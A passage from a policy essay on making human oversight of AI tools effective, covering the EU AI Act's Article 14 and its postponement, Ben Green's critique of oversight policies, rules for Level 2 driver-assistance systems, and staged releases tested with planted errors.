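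The best evidence for sorting cases in this way is the Swedish MASAI trial, which reserved the second radiologist for high-risk scans. The drawback is that people have to do the doubtful cases more slowly, often without help. Abstention also fails when the tool doesn't detect a difficult case in time, as in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

Most of these designs remove some of the convenience that made people want the tool, so a developer competing for customers has a reason to leave them out. This is an argument for a law requiring the supervision to be effective.

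### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

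Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. This protection is weak, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent the bias. Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, but it doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors or explicitly require anyone to measure that rate. A hospital could give a doctor a clear screen, a training course and an override button without learning that she misses half of the tool's errors.

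The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

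The European Parliament's *AI Act* attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The standards still in development could define "effectively" more precisely, for instance by including a planted-error test.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems already excessive and says the amendments only provided more time. She objects to those demands in general. Requiring a measured detection rate would add to the cost of compliance, but it would also give developers a definite standard to meet, and regulators could drop less informative paperwork.

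### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

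Gaube and colleagues share the concern that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they are more optimistic than Green about designing oversight that works.

Green proposes that before an institution uses a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. Under his proposal, a probation service that wanted an AI note-taker would need to show that its officers catch the tool's mistakes, in addition to having the developer's staff grade the tool's output.

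Nobody can fully observe how people will supervise a tool before they use it. The agency can plant errors in old cases to get a first estimate of how well officers check the tool, but officers may become less careful after months of good notes. Evidence from before release can therefore justify only a limited trial, during which the agency has to repeat the test.

Green's standard could also keep out a useful tool if regulators looked only at the detection rate. Suppose officers working alone make serious mistakes in 8% of their notes, and the tool makes them in 4%. If officers catch only a quarter of the tool's mistakes, the rate still falls to 3%, provided they add none of their own. The agency should still have to prove this improvement by comparing the notes officers write unaided with those they produce with the tool.

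His argument is strongest for governments, because someone on probation can't choose a different probation service, whereas a programmer who dislikes a coding agent can stop using it.

### Rules for Level 2 cars

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers the approval of driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It has sections on validating a system and on monitoring it in operation. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN commission that develops vehicle rules many countries share, and took effect on 22 September 2024.

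In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a wider version, which would let a car begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but not elsewhere. Tesla's system also allows hands-off driving in cities.

According to the working party's report, published by UNECE, Norway welcomed the stronger provisions on driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest. Its representative thought the wider freedoms might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft anyway and sent it to the main UN forum for vehicle rules.

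In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The standard, planned for 2027, would require cars to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

Rules of this kind make drivers more likely to be watching. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the next manoeuvre or type of road needs to know how often a watching driver corrects the software in time. The rules don't provide that figure, so the regulator could ask carmakers for it before each extension.

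### Whether this is waiting under another name

A staged release still makes most people wait at first. If Recidiviz required 300 clean meetings in each of its first two stages and 3,000 in the third, the three stages would take at least 36 weeks at its weekly limits. Officers outside the trial would not have the tool during that time.

Unlike simply waiting, a staged release lets some officers use the tool during the trial, which provides evidence that shadow mode can't. Those who want immediate release can object that everyone else loses the benefit in the meantime. That loss is usually small if the trial lasts only months and the tool is improving quickly, as in the arithmetic based on RAND's scenarios, but it becomes large if a regulator keeps extending the trial.

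The conditions would delay release indefinitely if a regulator demanded evidence that no small trial can supply. For example, no pilot will cover the 275 million miles needed to test a self-driving car's death rate. Early stages can rule out only the more common errors. Evidence about rare errors has to come from a larger fleet, which is why Fraade-Blanar and Kalra suggested raising the cap on the number of cars in steps.

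The time needed to meet the conditions depends heavily on the work. A law firm could plant 50 false citations in its drafts and know within a week or two how many its lawyers catch. A carmaker would need to film volunteers for months, long enough for the novelty to wear off, and add tests on a track or in a simulator. This would be slow, but it would involve far fewer people than selling the system to millions first. If the volunteers still missed too many errors, the carmaker would have to improve the monitoring or, like Waymo, build a car that doesn't need a driver to watch it.
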